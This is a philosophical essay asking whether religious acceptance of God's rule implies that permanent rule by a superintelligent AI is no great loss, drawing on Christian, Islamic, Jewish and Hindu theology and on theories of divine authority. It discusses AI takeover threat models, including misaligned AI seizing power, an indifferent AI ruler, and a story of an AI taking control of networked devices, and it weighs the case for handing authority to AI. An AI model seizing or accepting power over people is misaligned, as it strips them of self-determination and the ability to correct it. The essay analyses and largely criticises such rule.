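# Religious acceptance of God's rule and the question of rule by a superior AI

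## The argument from belief in God to rule by AI

Christians, Jews, Muslims and many other religious people believe that God governs the world, knows everything that happens in it and wants what is good for people. Many of them think they are better off for it. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually think that machines taking control would be among the worst things that could happen, even if humanity survived. But if being ruled by a wise and good God is no misfortune, it is unclear why being ruled by a wise and good machine would be one.

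In such a future, people could lose self-determination, their power, individually and collectively, to decide how they live and to change who governs them. They would lose it to a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define superintelligence as also outperforming humans economically and militarily. Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses self-determination. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, discusses one way this could happen, a takeover in which AI systems seize power from humans. People could also hand over power gradually because the machines make better decisions than they do.

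Some plans for AI would reduce the risk of extinction but raise the risk of permanent AI rule, so whether they are worth adopting depends on how bad disempowerment would be. Say a future in which humans survive and govern themselves has value 1, extinction has value 0, and a future in which humans live permanently under an AI ruler has value *v*. If a plan lowers the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent AI rule by 20, the chance of continued self-government falls by 15. The expected value then changes by 0.20*v* − 0.15, which is a gain only if *v* is above 0.75. The plan is therefore worth adopting if disempowerment is a mild loss, but not if it is nearly as bad as extinction. These figures are invented, but real choices of this kind also depend on *v*, which engineers can't measure because it depends on how much self-determination is worth.

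Most people seem to value human rule highly. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), an essay critical of the AI industry, reports a Blue Rose Research poll that asked a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures AI companies describe as success. In the poll, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. The poll is better evidence of how many people dislike the idea than of how strongly they dislike it, since a person can reject a world run by AI and still prefer it to everybody's death.

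Opinions on that comparison differ widely. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) calls the loss of autonomy an existential threat and a harm that no reward could make up for. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports the remarks of an employee of a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent "AI God" to rule a permanently disempowered humanity. He said this was not the outcome he preferred, but that it was much better than the one he most feared, in which everyone dies.

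Most American adults believe in God, so many of those who told the pollsters they reject rule by a superintelligence must also accept rule by a being far above them. The argument starts with these people.

### The argument in steps

1. Ordinary moral views include the views of religious people.
2. Many believers count subjection to an irresistible, all-knowing and good power as no loss.
3. A superior AI could resemble God in the respects that matter.
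4. So these believers should count the rule of such an AI as no great loss.
5. So ordinary moral views should not treat disempowerment as nearly as bad as extinction.

This argument is a reconstruction. Parts of it have been published, but no author seems to have set it out in full. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in Silicon Valley, lists several ways power could pass to AI and calls one of them "God": people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it shares their values, and tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo reads Alexander as favouring that option. *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, a bioethics essay from The Hastings Center, puts an AI in God's place in its title. No published author seems to have argued that what believers already accept supports a milder verdict on disempowerment.

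The argument depends heavily on how one gets from many people's opinions to "ordinary moral views" in step 1, though that step looks trivial. One way is to average everyone's opinions. Believers are a large share of humanity, so if they think subjection to a good power is harmless, the average should shift toward their view. Another way is to treat the argument as a demand for consistency, addressed only to believers. Anyone who welcomes God's rule but dreads a machine's must then explain the difference, and step 5 does not follow for anyone else. The believers' judgement is conditional. They hold that *if* a perfectly good and all-knowing power rules the world, its subjects are no worse off for it. People can accept or reject this whether or not they think God exists, so an atheist who replies that believers are mistaken about God slightly misses the point.

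Step 2 combines several questions. Many believers welcome providence, God's continuing care and direction of the world toward good ends. Their welcome does not settle whether such care takes away self-determination in the way that an AI government would, or whether a power that nobody can check dominates people even while it treats them well.

The argument depends most on step 3, though the vague phrase "the respects that matter" obscures this. A superintelligence has superior intelligence by definition, and an AI that rules is assumed to have irresistible power, but neither the definition nor the assumption makes it good. *The Divine Attributes of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the religion website Patheos, cites the mathematician I. J. Good's point that people who created a superintelligence would afterwards live according to its whims. It adds that such a being might be benevolent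 or capricious, "a god of light" or "a god of darkness". Believers do not usually think of God's character as uncertain in this way. But people who build an AI can try to decide beforehand what it will care about, and no believer supposes that anyone did this for God.

The conclusion in step 4, "no great loss", is weaker than the premise in step 2, "no loss", because an AI could at best be partly like God. Step 5 is weaker still, since it only compares disempowerment with extinction. The lab employee made the same comparison without appealing to religion, so step 5 may well be true even if the argument from belief in God fails. If the argument worked, it would add a reason to think that many people already hold a milder view of disempowerment than the one they give to pollsters. The argument can also be reversed. A believer who accepts step 3 and is quite certain that life under a superior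 AI would be terrible has a reason to doubt that subjection to God is harmless.

### Two imagined rulers

Step 3 concerns what an AI *could* be like, and "rule by AI" covers very different things. It helps to fix two cases.

The caring AI ruler holds final power over humans and reliably acts for their good. Krook describes the closest published model of such a ruler. The AI in that paper serves humanity's best interests, but people still lose their autonomy through convenience. Krook defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life without external control. As the AI's judgement improves, deciding for oneself what job to do, whom to date or how to vote becomes irrational because it leads to worse results. Institutions also come to prefer the AI's decisions. Krook compares the result to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in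 which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them.

In a town of ten thousand people under this ruler, nobody would be poor. The AI would detect a man's cancer two years before any doctor would have, and a nurse would visit him while he still felt well. The town council would decide about the library and the bandstand, and its decisions would stand unless the AI expected somebody to get hurt. In that case, the AI would overrule the council and give a good explanation. Neither the man nor his grandchildren would be able to vote the AI out.

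Krook uses the example of the "happy slave" to show that something is badly wrong in such a town. Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that slaves were content and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy, and Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because slaveholders lied about how slaves fared, whereas the caring AI ruler, by stipulation, does people good. Believers also pose a problem for Krook, since many call themselves servants of God and mean by this that they live happily.

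The indifferent AI ruler has taken power for its own ends and merely leaves humans alive. In the same town, it wants land, electricity and cooling water for purposes nobody there understands. It has ignored the residents since the takeover, apart from disabling whatever they might have used against it. One spring its machines dam the river. The fields downstream dry out, and the council sends a petition but gets no reply. The man dies of his cancer, which the AI had the ability but no reason to cure.

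The analogy with God does not apply to the second town. Step 2 is about a good power, and believers do not hold that any irresistible power is fine to live under. The AI ruler there has the power and the knowledge but does not care about the people it rules.

This matters because the indifferent ruler is the more likely of the two after a misaligned takeover, in which an AI with goals its makers never intended seizes control. Bensinger and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods. Many researchers are less pessimistic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whom they quote, once called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and another time put the risk above half. But even if the odds are better than Bensinger and colleagues think, an AI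 that seized power in pursuit of unintended goals would care about human welfare only by luck. A faint liking for humans might not be enough, because an agent that can get as much as it wants of what it values most has little reason to devote resources to what it values only slightly.

On the scale where extinction is worth 0 and self-government 1, life under a caring ruler might be worth 0.5 and life under an indifferent one 0.1. If humans survive a takeover and have a 1 in 10 chance of a caring ruler, *v* is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.14. If the argument from belief in God then persuades everyone that life under the caring ruler is worth 0.9, *v* rises to 0.18. The argument could therefore succeed completely in its claim about a caring ruler and still barely change how bad a takeover looks.

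People living under one of these rulers might also find it hard to tell which kind they had. In the short story *I Did This Without Your Knowledge* by joec (2026), a teenager wakes to phone messages from an AI that controls every device connected to the internet. It tells him that he and his family are safe and that it is now responsible for the planet. It says it can make anyone unconscious but expects that it will seldom do so without warning. It also says it will need human workers for some months, will pay them high wages, and will not penalise anyone who declines. A caring ruler could have sent these messages, but so could an indifferent one that needed people to work and stay calm.

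### The dispute of November 2026

The odds may be better if people choose to give an AI power, and do so only once they are satisfied that it is benevolent, though Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this. Writers on AI call such a choice "handover", and it became a matter of public dispute in autumn 2026. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society, and he urged the audience to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

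On November 25, the news site Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The report cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". It also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and his remark that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both spoken in favor of human control without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine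 human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for more efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which greater speed does not justify. He also accused the reporting of confusing AI that governs society, which he opposes, with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) describes his views on AI that completes tasks as more mixed. He thinks giving AI systems more freedom would save many lives in some uses, but he wants other uses slowed or stopped. He also accused rival executives of repeating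 slogans about human agency while building the same kind of product.

Taken literally, Amodei's "never" forbids the trade that step 5 would make easier, because security is one of the goods for which people might give up self-determination. Axios stood by its report despite Amodei's denial, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a fair inference from Amodei's writing and from plainer statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is more sympathetic to Amodei. He calls the Axios framing uncharitable, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, and traces the slide to a 2023 presentation that he doubts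 went through full corporate approval. His broader complaint is that no AI company has a stable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligence, and the only alternative he knows of that is less bad than handover is not to build it.

By December 1 the dispute had reached the opinion pages of *Time*, where Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warned that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Maryland governor Wes Moore had already brought religion into the dispute. In the week of Axios's first report, he told the outlet that, according to the Book of Genesis, God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Moore reasoned from scripture to the opposite of step 4.

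## What believers accept when they submit to God

Governor Moore took Genesis to mean that God left it to people to run the Earth. Many of the believers in step 2, who don't consider subjection to God a loss, would agree with him. Whether step 2 is true depends on what these believers think they have given up.

"Submitting to God" can mean trusting that events are in good hands, obeying God's commands, or handing over one's own decisions. People can do any one of these without the others. A woman whose son is at sea may trust his captain, though the captain gives her no orders and decides nothing for her. A conscript may obey a general he thinks is incompetent. An adult under a conservatorship may distrust the guardian who makes his decisions. Obedience settles only the questions that the commands cover, and people still have to decide the rest.

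The AI that Krook describes takes over decisions about jobs, partners and votes. Belief in God supports accepting such an AI only if believers hand over such decisions to God and are content to have done so. Trusting God without handing over these decisions would provide much less support.

### Christianity

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work still shapes Catholic teaching, held that God plans everything that happens, including what happens to each individual. In *God's Providence*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says that God alone makes the plan but carries it out through creatures, which theologians call secondary causes. When a farmer grows wheat, God is at work, and so are the farmer, the soil and the rain. Aquinas thinks God doesn't need their help but works through them out of generosity, to give creatures "the dignity of causal activity".

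People have more of this dignity than the rain does, because they deliberate and choose what to do. Yet Aquinas also traces their free choices back to God, so nothing they do falls outside God's plan. He reconciles these claims by arguing that God plans how things happen as well as what happens. Some events happen necessarily, while others, including free choices, happen contingently, meaning that they could have gone otherwise. Aquinas compares God to a master who sends two servants to the same place without telling either about the other. The servants think they met by chance, but the master arranged it. Theologians have argued for centuries about how much freedom this leaves people.

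Aquinas also distinguishes God, the universal cause, from particular causes, which can block one another, as water stops wood from burning. In his account, God works through all the particular causes and so does not have to overcome any of them. An AI ruler would be another particular cause, and when it overruled a town council, the council's decision would not take effect.

Catholic doctrine still follows Aquinas closely here. In the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, Jesus asks for "childlike abandonment" to a Father who knows that people need food and drink. But the *Catechism* also describes God as giving creatures "the dignity of acting on their own" and entrusting humans with responsibility for the earth. In this doctrine, God permits moral evil because he respects his creatures' freedom.

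John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, thought that views of this kind could give God too little control. His *Institutes of the Christian Religion* attacks the idea that God supplies the power to act while humans steer, because this makes "man a partner with God". He holds that God governs human plans and wills so that they move exactly as he has destined. In one of his examples, a merchant strays from his companions in a forest and robbers murder him. Calvin holds that God decreed this death as well as foreseeing it. He found this belief a great comfort. He lists everyday dangers, such as shipwrecks and falling roof tiles, and asks how people could bear them if they believed that they struck at random.

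Step 2 seems to fit Calvin better than anyone, since he welcomes a control more complete than any machine could have. But he thought believers should still make decisions. His critics argued that if God has fixed the day of a man's death, it is pointless for him to call a doctor or avoid a road with robbers on it. Calvin answered that God decrees the means together with the end, so a danger may not be fatal because God has supplied a remedy and the man uses it. He added that God has hidden the future, so that people have to prepare for it as uncertain.

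Calvin relies here on a distinction between God's secret will, which governs events, and the will that God has revealed in scripture. Believers obey the revealed will. They also trust the secret will, but they can't use it to make decisions because they don't know what it is, so they have to deliberate like everyone else. Krook's AI would remove this ignorance, so people would no longer need to deliberate.

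### Islam

The word *islam* means submission, and Islamic law covers prayer, food, marriage, inheritance and trade, so obedience is a large part of practising the religion. But Muslim jurists traditionally class many acts as merely permitted, which leaves much of daily life to the believer's own judgement.

Muslims call trust in God *tawakkul*. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, gives God at least as much control as Calvin does. In *Revival of Religious Learnings*, he compares people who look no further than human causes to an ant that watches a pen blacken a page and never notices the writer. He then imagines a man who asks the paper why its face has turned black. The paper blames the ink, the ink blames the pen, and the man then questions the hand, the strength in the hand, the will and knowledge. None of them accepts responsibility, because God is the only real doer.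 Al-Ghazali still insists that believers respect ordinary causes. He thinks anyone who ignores them misuses the intellect and dishonours the Prophet's example and the law.

The best-known saying about tawakkul has the same moral. A man asked Muhammad whether he should let his camel loose and trust in God. Muhammad answered, "Tie her and trust in Allah," in the version that Abu Amina Elias (2023) translates in *Hadith on Tawakkul* and that a modern scholar grades as fair. The more famous version, in al-Tirmidhi's collection, has weaker support, and Amrayn's *The Hadith*, an online text of the collection, includes an early critic's rejection of this version. The same idea also appears in a story in *Trust in Allah*, a collection of Islamic traditions. Ali, Muhammad's son-in-law, finds some healthy men sitting idle in a mosque. They tell him that they are the ones who trust in God, and he replies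 that they are living off other people.

Some Muslims have understood trust more strictly. In a saying quoted in Young Muslim Digest's *Ahadith on Aspects of Reposing Trust in Allah (swt)*, Muhammad promises that seventy thousand of his followers will enter Paradise without a reckoning, because they use no incantations, believe in no omens and trust in their Lord. Some ascetics took sayings like this as a reason to refuse medicine. Ghazzali ranks several degrees of trust. At the lowest, a person relies on God as a client relies on a capable lawyer. At the highest, he has handed over every decision, like a corpse in the hands of the person washing it, but Ghazzali thought this state rare and unlikely to last.

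Many Muslims also believe that God made human beings his deputies. In the Qur'an (2:30), God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth. The angels object that humans will do harm and shed blood, and God answers that he knows what they do not. Translators often render *khalifa* as "vicegerent", someone who governs for another, though according to Quran.is, the word literally means a successor. Afif and Setiawan (2026) argue in *Eco-Relational Khalīfah* that the idea of a divine deputy arose after Muhammad's time, as the caliphs consolidated their rule. They say the idea had grown into a general human dominion over nature only by the late nineteenth century. If they are right, the verse is weaker evidence that Islam has always assigned the government of the earth to people. But even on their reading, God gives humans a place on earth despite the angels' objection, which resembles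 a common reason for wanting machines to take over.

### Judaism

Judaism describes God's rule as a covenant, an agreement with obligations on both sides, and in the Hebrew Bible people argue with God about whether he is keeping it. In Genesis 18, Abraham learns that God may destroy Sodom and asks whether God will kill the innocent with the guilty. God agrees to spare the city if fifty innocent people live there, and Abraham bargains the number down to ten.

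Abraham cannot know more than God or love justice more, so it is puzzling that God lets him argue. Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, reads the passage as God's invitation to object in *Challenging God*, an essay on the site Sefaria. Sacks explains that justice requires a hearing, so somebody must speak for the accused even when the judge cannot err. He concludes that God needs humanity as a partner in administering justice. Calvin had used the word "partner" for the view he rejected. Still, Abraham could object but could not overrule God. Sodom did not contain ten innocent people, and God destroyed it.

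The rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate, also asked whether the people had freely agreed to the covenant. One taught that God held Mount Sinai over the Israelites like a barrel and threatened to bury them there if they refused the Torah, his law. Another said this gave them strong grounds for protest, since people can disown an agreement made under threat. A third answered that the Jews willingly accepted the Torah again centuries later in Persia. Blau, in *Freedom, Coercion, and the Nature of the Covenant*, describes later readings of this exchange. Rabbi Meir Simcha of Dvinsk took the mountain as a figure of speech but thought the coercion was real, because nobody who had experienced God so directly could have refused. The Maharal of Prague denied that God made any threat and read the words about burial as a warning of how much depended on a free choice.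 The rabbis in this passage evidently thought that consent mattered, though Blau notes that one could also argue that God may command whatever he wants without it.

The Talmud's story of the Oven of Akhnai goes further. Rabbi Eliezer and his colleagues disagree over whether an oven made of separate segments can become ritually impure. In Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*, a modern translation, Eliezer gives every argument he can think of and then turns to miracles. A carob tree leaps from its place, a stream runs backwards and the walls of the study hall begin to fall, but his colleagues are not persuaded. Then a voice from heaven declares that Eliezer is right. Rabbi Joshua stands up and quotes Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi explains that God has already given the Torah, which tells them to follow the majority. The prophet Elijah later reports that God smiled and said his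 children had triumphed over him.

Joshua argues with God from God's own text, as the scholar Daniel Boyarin puts it in a passage on Sefaria, and does not reject God's authority. The rabbis still intend to obey the law, but they claim the right to decide what it means. They interpret it rather freely, since the verse they cite for majority rule is, on its plain meaning, a warning against following a crowd into wrongdoing. After the majority prevails, the rabbis burn the things Eliezer had declared pure and ostracize him, and when he weeps, a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley are damaged.

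The story complicates any argument that uses God's rule to justify rule by a machine. Nobody in it doubts that the voice from heaven comes from a being who knows better, but the rabbis still think the decision is theirs.

### Hinduism and Buddhism

Hindus hold too many views of God to share one account of surrender, but the Srivaishnavas, a South Indian tradition, have debated it with unusual precision. They worship Vishnu together with the goddess Lakshmi and follow the theologian Ramanuja, who taught around 1100. They seek release from the cycle of rebirth through *prapatti*, or self-surrender to Vishnu. In the centuries after Ramanuja, they split over how much the person who surrenders has to do.

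One school compares the soul to a young monkey, which clings to its mother as she carries it. Its leading thinker, Vedanta Desika, argued that God waits for some small act by the soul, because otherwise he would have no fair reason to save one person before another. The other school compares the soul to a kitten, which its mother picks up by the neck. Its best-known teacher, Pillai Lokacharya, argued that grace would not be wholly free if it depended on a human act, and that people who thought their own surrender had saved them would still be relying on themselves.

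Followers of the cat's way give up only the attempt to save themselves from rebirth, and they still make ordinary decisions. For example, they have fought the monkey school in court for generations over who leads the prayers at a temple in Kanchipuram. The Bhagavad Gita, a scripture that both schools revere, also combines surrender with choice. Near its end, Krishna, who is Vishnu in human form, tells the warrior Arjuna to reflect on everything he has heard and then do as he wishes. Three verses later, he tells Arjuna to take refuge in him alone.

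Step 2 hardly applies to Buddhists, because Buddhism has no creator who rules the world. Early Buddhist texts contain many gods, but these gods die and are reborn like everyone else. In one discourse, a god who arrives first in an empty world wrongly concludes that he created those who came after him. In another, the Buddha objects to the belief that a creator causes everything people experience, because that belief would leave them no reason to make an effort. Calvin's critics made much the same objection. Pure Land Buddhists are closer to the cat school, since they rely on a buddha called Amida to bring them to a better rebirth, but Amida did not make the world and does not govern it.

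### A medical decision

A woman of fifty-eight learns that she has a slow-growing tumour. Surgeons can remove it, but 2 in 100 patients die from the operation. She can instead have a scan every six months, but the tumour may spread while she waits. Her granddaughter is getting married in the spring. The figures are invented, but believers and unbelievers often face choices like this.

If she is a Calvinist, she must still weigh the 2% risk of the operation against the risk of waiting, just as an atheist would. She believes God has already decreed whether she will live or die, but it doesn't follow that the operation makes no difference. Calvin's reply to that argument is that God may have decreed that she will live *because* she has the operation, and she doesn't know whether he has.

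A Muslim who takes seriously the saying about tying one's camel and trusting in God would get treatment and leave the result to God. Ghazzali argued in a section of his chapter that taking medicine is compatible with trust. A Hindu of the cat school may be sure that Vishnu will save her whatever happens to her body, but she cannot choose a treatment on that basis.

Obedience to God can rule out some of her options. A Catholic may decline a treatment that is too burdensome, but she may not ask a doctor to end her life. An Orthodox Jew might ask a rabbi whether the duty to preserve life allows her to delay treatment until after the wedding. The rabbi would answer from texts and earlier rulings, and another rabbi might disagree. Within these limits, she makes the choice and can take into account her wish to dance at the wedding.

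Belief in providence may matter more after she has decided. It can make the night before the operation less frightening and help her accept a bad result. It does not excuse carelessness. If her husband forgets to pass on a call from the hospital and she dies, he may believe that God had fixed the day of her death, but Calvin would still have him blame himself for neglecting someone in his care.

Some believers do hand decisions like this over to God. A few Christian groups refuse medicine and rely on prayer, and many more people ask God for a sign and act on what they take to be his answer. If the woman follows such a sign, she sees God's choice as replacing her own. Most religious patients, however, ask God for help and then talk to the surgeon.

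### How far step 2 holds

Step 2 is true of many Christians, Muslims, Jews and Hindus if it concerns final power. They believe that God can do whatever he wants with the world and that nobody can remove him, and they do not regard this as a misfortune. Even the rabbis who overruled the heavenly voice never claimed that they could choose another God. This counts in the argument's favor, because the ability to change who governs is part of self-determination, and these believers do not miss having it over God.

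Far fewer believers support step 2 if it means that people lose nothing when someone else makes their decisions. Besides those who refuse medicine, the clearest cases are mystics and members of religious orders. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, asked members to let their superiors direct them like a lifeless body, much like the corpse in Ghazzali's image. But Jesuits choose this life and can leave it. Their example suggests that some people find it good to hand over decisions, not that they would find it harmless if everyone had to do so permanently.

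Step 2 would be more accurate if it said that many believers do not consider it a loss to live under the final power of a good God who leaves most decisions to them. Krook's AI does not fit this description. The caring AI ruler of the imagined town comes closer, since it leaves the council most of its decisions, but it steps in to prevent harm, which God, as most believers know him, usually does not do. Aquinas explained that someone who looks after a particular thing removes every defect he can, while God, who looks after the whole, permits some evils for the sake of other goods, such as the persecution without which martyrs could not show patience.

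Believers have often struggled, as Job did, to accept that God allows evil he could prevent. Most would think an AI wicked if it could stop a murder but let it happen out of respect for the murderer's freedom. Yet believers who want an AI to leave people as free as God does would also have to want it to allow such murders.

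## What would give God authority, and whether an AI could have it

Most believers think God is wise and good, and also entitled to give them orders. A footballer accepts the referee's decisions but would not accept the same decisions from a spectator, even one with a better view. If believers are content to live under God partly because he is entitled to rule, this entitlement is one of "the respects that matter" in step 3. An AI could lack this entitlement even if it were as wise and kind as a machine can be.

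Philosophers call this entitlement practical authority. Someone has practical authority over other people if they have a duty to do what he commands because he commands it. When a mother tells her son to clean his room, part of his reason for cleaning it is that she told him to. But when a doctor tells a patient to avoid grapefruit because it interferes with his tablets, the patient would have the same reason to avoid it if nobody had told him. The doctor has only theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe things.

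### Murphy's two theses

Mark Murphy, in *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), uses this distinction to separate two claims about God. The compliance thesis is that everyone always has a decisive reason to do what God commands, so doing anything else would be unreasonable. The authority thesis is that everyone has a duty to obey God's commands because they are his. Murphy, a Catholic, accepts the compliance thesis but thinks none of the usual arguments for the authority thesis works.

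Omniscience alone does not prove that God has authority. Suppose God tells a farmer to leave a field fallow this year. God cannot be wrong about the field, so the farmer would be foolish to plough it. But his reason to leave it alone is that the soil is exhausted, and God's command only informs him of this, as a doctor informs a patient.

Goodness matters as well as knowledge, because a being who knew everything could still mislead people. A good God would command only what people have reason to do. Pruss (2007), in a conference paper on Murphy's argument, explains that this is still not enough for authority, because the farmer may have every reason to leave the field fallow without being obliged to count the command itself as one of them.

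An omnipotent God could threaten the farmer, but threats do not create authority either. *Divine authority as divine parenthood* (Hadsell, 2024) gives the example of a bully who demands lunch money. Students should hand it over to avoid getting hurt, not because the bully has any claim to it. God could also give people reasons to act without threatening them. If he flooded a valley, everyone in it would have a reason to climb to higher ground, but they would not be obeying him by doing so.

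The caring AI ruler also has great knowledge, goodwill and irresistible power. If God's perfect knowledge, goodness and power do not give him authority, lesser degrees of them cannot give it to a machine. Even the compliance thesis is only roughly true of the AI, because it can make mistakes. If it gives each of the town's ten thousand residents one instruction a day and one in a thousand is wrong, about ten people a day will get bad instructions. Residents would be sensible to follow most of its instructions, but they could not assume that disobeying it is always unreasonable.

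### Authority by submission

Murphy thinks God has authority only over people who have submitted to him. Dodsworth (2011), in *Understanding Divine Authority*, compares this to joining the army. A drill sergeant's orders bind a civilian only once he enlists. Murphy thinks submission to God should go further than enlistment and cover every part of a person's life. Submission does not require a promise. For example, a man who knows that he should not drink too much, but not how much is too much, can let his wife set the limit. Her decision then settles the question for him until he has good reason to reconsider. People who submit to God let him settle all such questions.

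Murphy gives three reasons for submitting to God. God reasons better than people do, people owe him gratitude, and he can coordinate what they do, as a state does when it decides which side of the road they drive on. Murphy thinks these reasons are decisive and that people who refuse are deeply unreasonable, though not disobedient, because they are not yet under God's authority. He also denies that submitting means giving up one's agency, since God values people's ability to run their own lives and issues only a limited set of commands. The philosopher James Rachels disagreed, arguing that no moral agent could commit himself to obeying anyone so completely.

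Dodsworth doubts that a private decision to obey can create authority. He imagines deciding to wear whatever a television meteorologist recommends. If he then ignores her advice, he is inconsistent, but she has no special right to complain. If she hears of his decision and recommends a parka on a muggy day to amuse herself, he can stop listening. Dodsworth argues that real authority includes the right to hold people to account, as a sergeant can when she disciplines her troops. He allows that God, unlike the meteorologist, would always know about a person's decision and would presumably respond to it, which might repair Murphy's account.

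If Murphy is right, neither God nor the caring AI ruler has authority over people who have not submitted, which helps the argument from belief in God a little. A resident of the town could submit to the AI for some of the same reasons people submit to God. It reasons better than she does, and it could decide who takes water from the river in a dry summer. But it would rule her whether or not she submitted. If she later withdrew her submission, as Murphy thinks people can with God, the AI would lose its authority over her but would still overrule her council.

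Murphy's later work points to another similarity between God and the AI. In *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, he summarises his argument that an absolutely perfect being would never intend evil but need not promote its creatures' well-being. If so, God cares for people because he has chosen to, and he would have been just as perfect if he had not. An AI could likewise be just as intelligent without caring about anyone. Still, believers could be sure that God never intends evil, while an AI's intelligence does not guarantee that the AI never will.

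### God as a parent

Many believers would find it strange to say God has no authority over people who ignore him. Hadsell tries to show that God has authority over everyone, and starts with human parents. Kant argued that because parents bring a child into the world without the child's consent, they must make the child content with life as far as they can. Hadsell compares parents to a driver who injures somebody and then has to help her. Children need more than food and shelter, so parents who abandon their child without a good reason wrong the child even if somebody else takes over the care.

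God also caused everyone to exist, working through their parents, and Hadsell concludes that God therefore has a duty to enter into a relationship with each of them. But God is holy and people are not, and Hadsell thinks that only holy beings can have this relationship with God, so God has to make people holy. He has to do this by teaching them, because simply rewriting their characters would violate their dignity or fail to form them properly. Hadsell thinks that this kind of teaching requires commands that people have to obey. Since God must be able to do whatever he has a duty to do, he must have the authority to give those commands.

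Classical theists hold that God is essentially all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good and dependent on nothing. Some of them deny that he owes anything to anyone. Hadsell suggests to them that God may owe it only to himself to act in keeping with his loving character.

On this argument, God's authority extends to people who want nothing to do with him. Hadsell imagines a rebel who refuses to be made holy. He argues that deep down she longs for God, and that parents keep the right to give orders to a child who will never obey. But this authority covers only commands that help to make people holy, so God could not rightfully command anything vile.

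Swan (2026), in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, objects that normal adults are not children. Parents may worry about a grown daughter's finances all their lives, and they may advise her, warn her and plead with her, but they can no longer order her to be home by nine. A parent's duties therefore outlast the parent's authority, and even if God must always help people to become holy, it does not follow that he may command them. Teachers, pastors and friends also help to form people's characters without having a right to command them. Hadsell anticipated part of this objection and replied that parental authority lasts until the parent's task is finished, and that making someone holy takes at least a lifetime. This explains why God would stay concerned with adults, but Swan seems right that it does not explain why he could still give them orders.

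Hadsell's argument doesn't directly support either of the imagined AI rulers, because people made the AI, not the other way round. If causing someone to exist creates parental duties, the engineers may have duties to the AI, and perhaps some authority over it. A future AI might help to bring people into existence, say by running a fertility clinic. Hadsell mentions the worry that his principle would make fertility doctors count as parents, and thinks another philosopher has answered it. The reason the doctors don't count as parents would presumably apply to the AI too.

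A defender of AI rule could drop parenthood and keep the rest of the argument. Hadsell also thinks that people who make others vulnerable take on duties to them. An AI that ran the town's hospital, waterworks and food supply would have made everyone there depend on it, and it might need authority to look after them properly. But a kidnapper also makes his captives depend on him. His duty to feed them doesn't give him a right to their obedience, even if obedience would make feeding them easier. He ought to let them go, and an AI that seized power ought to give it back if it can do so safely.

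Some philosophers argue instead that people belong to God because he made them from nothing. Hadsell answers that owning something does not entitle the owner to its obedience. At most, God's ownership would mean that nobody else may interfere with what he does with people. That might be enough to justify providence, since directing events is different from issuing commands. The AI could not claim even this right, because it did not make the people it rules.

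### Covenant

Swan thinks adults come under God's authority by making a covenant with him. In Exodus, Moses sets out God's terms and the people answer together that they will do everything God has said. Swan holds that they could have refused, and that the law bound them because they accepted it. Later generations accepted it again, in Moab before they entered the Promised Land, at Shechem under Joshua and after the exile. Every seventh year, all the people, including the children and the foreigners who lived among them, gathered to hear the law read aloud. Other nations did not have to keep Israel's dietary laws, and Swan accepts the conclusion that most people are not under God's full authority.

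He also thinks that a covenant suits adults because it consists of general rules that they can consider beforehand. A father may tell one daughter to finish her homework at the kitchen table and leave her more reliable sister to do as she likes. Adults should not have to live under orders tailored to each of them. Krook's AI, which works out the best job and the best partner for each person, is more like the father than like a body of law.

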